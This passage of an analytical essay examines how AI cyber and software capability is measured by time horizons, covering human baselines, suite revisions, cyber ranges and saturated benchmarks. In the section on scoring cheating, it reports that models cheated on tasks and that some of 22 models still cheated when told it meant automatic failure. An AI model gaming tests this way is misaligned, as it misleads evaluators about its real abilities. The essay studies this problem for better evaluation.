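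Security Boulevard attributes much of the fall to AI, because median times were lower after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than before it:

| Difficulty | Median before | Median after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 minutes | 29 minutes | −47% |
| Medium | 106 minutes | 73 minutes | −32% |
| Hard | 261 minutes | 191 minutes | −27% |
| Insane | 927 minutes | 303 minutes | −67% |

But times were already falling before ChatGPT. The midpoints of the two periods are more than four years apart, and a steady decline of 16.5% a year would cut times by about 54% in that span. Times in three of the four groups fell by less than that. The fourth group, "insane", has only 15 machines in the later period. The medians therefore don't show that AI sped up the decline.

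A drop like picoCTF's in 2026 would matter much more. Suppose an evaluator builds two equally difficult suites, one from the hard challenges of 2025 and the other from those of 2026. A model that solves half of each would have a 50% horizon of around 40 minutes on the first suite and 5 minutes on the second. The horizon would appear to have halved three times in a year without any change in the model.

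This problem arises when evaluators add new tasks or replace old times. Cybench's times are fixed and come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, when AI could solve few of its tasks. Timed baselines are also safer than competition records because an evaluator can forbid AI and check the recordings. However, more and more professionals use AI at work, so a time measured without AI may stop reflecting how long the work takes them. Evaluators could report times with and without AI, as long as they don't mix them in one trend.

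The meaning of expertise tiers can change for the same reason. Nearly half of active first-time picoCTF participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with between 20% and 26% in most earlier years. If AI tools caused the increase, a beginner may now be able to do a task that once needed an apprentice. The label "apprentice" would then be right only for people working without AI, and none of AISI's four definitions specifies what tools the person has.

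### When evaluators revise the scale

Even if tasks and people stayed the same, evaluators would sometimes change their methods. When METR enlarged its software suite in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53 others, mostly to replace confusing or faulty tasks. It also moved to different testing software, which had a smaller effect. The horizons of models that hadn't changed at all moved by up to 57%:

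| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the later GPT-4 version's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises two-year growth from about 21-fold to 48-fold. METR believes the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

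METR tested only 14 of the 33 earlier models again on its new suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Its trend since 2019 therefore still uses results from the old suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Cyber evaluators will have the same problem whenever they change their tasks, unless they keep access to old models.

In March 2026, METR corrected its overly flat curves, which had a smaller effect. The mistake had shortened the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones, so progress looked slightly too fast. The correction reduced horizons by at most 20%, which equals about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

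### How to count cheating

A scoring decision can matter far more than either revision. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same runs. These horizons are for software tasks, not hacking.

| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
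| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts isn't neutral either, because it removes all the data on several long tasks that would have helped most to estimate the horizon.

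Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the question is whether the model did the work. But it can underestimate what the model can do, as Opus 4.8's results on Cybench suggest. Rerunning the same tasks with an explicit rule against cheating would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even when Kouremetis and colleagues told models that cheating would mean automatic failure, eight of the 22 passed at least one task by cheating.

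A change in how often models cheat can also look like a change in ability. If a new model cheats on more of the long tasks than its predecessor, its horizon will rise or fall depending on how evaluators score cheating. Results from different years are comparable only if evaluators apply the same scoring rule to all of them and check the logs equally carefully.

### What the remedies cost

Longer tasks would let evaluators measure stronger models, but timing people on them is expensive. For a task that takes an expert 40 hours, four successful attempts at $100 an hour would cost $16,000. If half of all attempts failed after 40 hours, getting four successes would cost twice as much, and 20 such tasks would cost $640,000. Evaluators would also have to find security experts who can spare a week. If AISI's estimate of a 14-hour horizon at 80% reliability is right, a doubling time of 4.7 months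 would bring the horizon to 40 hours in about seven months.

Fixing the token budget adds no expense and leaves some failures to measure. But it only delays saturation, as Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's longest tasks shows.

Private tasks protect against published solutions, but outsiders can't check the tasks or their human times. Live contests provide new tasks that outsiders can inspect afterwards. Lee and colleagues built a system that lets many agents enter a contest through one team account and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the human rankings hardly change. But every contest has different challenges, and the people whose times are recorded may have had help from AI.

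An evaluator could detect drift in human times by having new people attempt some of the old tasks every year without AI. Timing four people on each of 20 tasks that take two hours would cost about $16,000 a year. If their times stayed the same while competition times fell, the contestants' tools would probably be the reason. Private tasks would suit this better, because participants must not have seen the tasks before.

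Evaluators can also learn more from tasks that models already solve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the record of how a model solved easy tasks predicts its performance on harder ones. A language model compared pairs of successful records, including some from Cybench, and judged which showed more ability. Across four subjects, predictions made this way had about a fifth of the error that came from assuming every new model would perform like the average older one.

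The method failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. The predictions for hacking also became much worse without the model's written reasoning, which developers of closed models often withhold. The method produces an abstract ability score, which can't extend a scale in human hours unless someone links the two.

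### Cyber ranges and active defenders

Cyber ranges also extend the human scale, by using attacks with many steps that take an expert a long time. A model that doesn't finish still gets credit for the steps it completed. By AISI's latest estimate, its 32-step attack on a corporate network takes an expert 20 hours, compared with 12 hours for the longest task in the narrow suite.

The human time is uncertain, though. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* still put it at 14 hours and equated the best run with about 6 of them. If the 20-hour estimate lengthens every step in the same proportion, that run equalled about 8.6 hours of human work, and the model's share stays at 43%. If all the extra time belongs to the last ten steps, which the run didn't complete, the run still equalled only about 6 hours, and the share falls to 30%.

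Ranges can saturate quickly too. On the second range, a seven-step attack on industrial equipment, the best models released by February 2026 averaged no more than 1.4 steps. By May, AISI had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all seven steps. The two Astra models have since completed the newer range, Zero Energy.

RAND argues that tests now need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Adding defenders would make the tests more realistic and much harder to saturate. But defenders are expensive, and a test's difficulty would then depend on their skill as well as the attacker's. An attack that takes an expert 20 hours on an unwatched network might take twice as long against an average security team and fail against a very good one. To compare results over the years, evaluators would need defenders of constant ability, or automated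 defences that they never update. If they froze the defences in 2026, results would remain comparable but the tests would gradually become less realistic.

### A trend line that reaches the ceiling

When a model solves every task in a suite, its horizon has no finite estimate, but the result still gives evaluators a lower bound. Suppose the longest task takes 8 hours and the best models' horizons are 1, 2 and 4 hours at six-month intervals. If the next two models, released 18 and 24 months after the first, solve every task, evaluators know only that both horizons are above 8 hours.

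These results are consistent with a horizon that keeps doubling every six months, one that jumps to 100 hours at month 18, or one that reaches 9 hours and then stops growing. They support a doubling time of about six months for the first year and show that progress continued past 8 hours. They do not show how fast the horizon grew between the last two models.

It is better to treat both models as censored data, like the experts who gave up before finishing a timed task, and record each as 8 hours or more. Plotting them at exactly 8 hours would flatten the fitted line and lengthen the doubling time from 6 months to 7.5, while leaving them out would discard the evidence that growth continued. Treating them as censored rules out trends that are too slow, but many faster ones remain possible.

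AISI's results from May 2026 can be read the same way. Its doubling time of 4.7 months came from models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and most of those models failed often enough to be measured. The two newer models were clearly above that trend, but AISI's tasks weren't long enough to show how quickly their success rates fall as tasks get longer. If the 14-hour horizon from July is an extrapolation beyond AISI's longest task, the doubling times of 40 to 50 days also depend partly on the shape of the curve at task lengths with no results to check it against.
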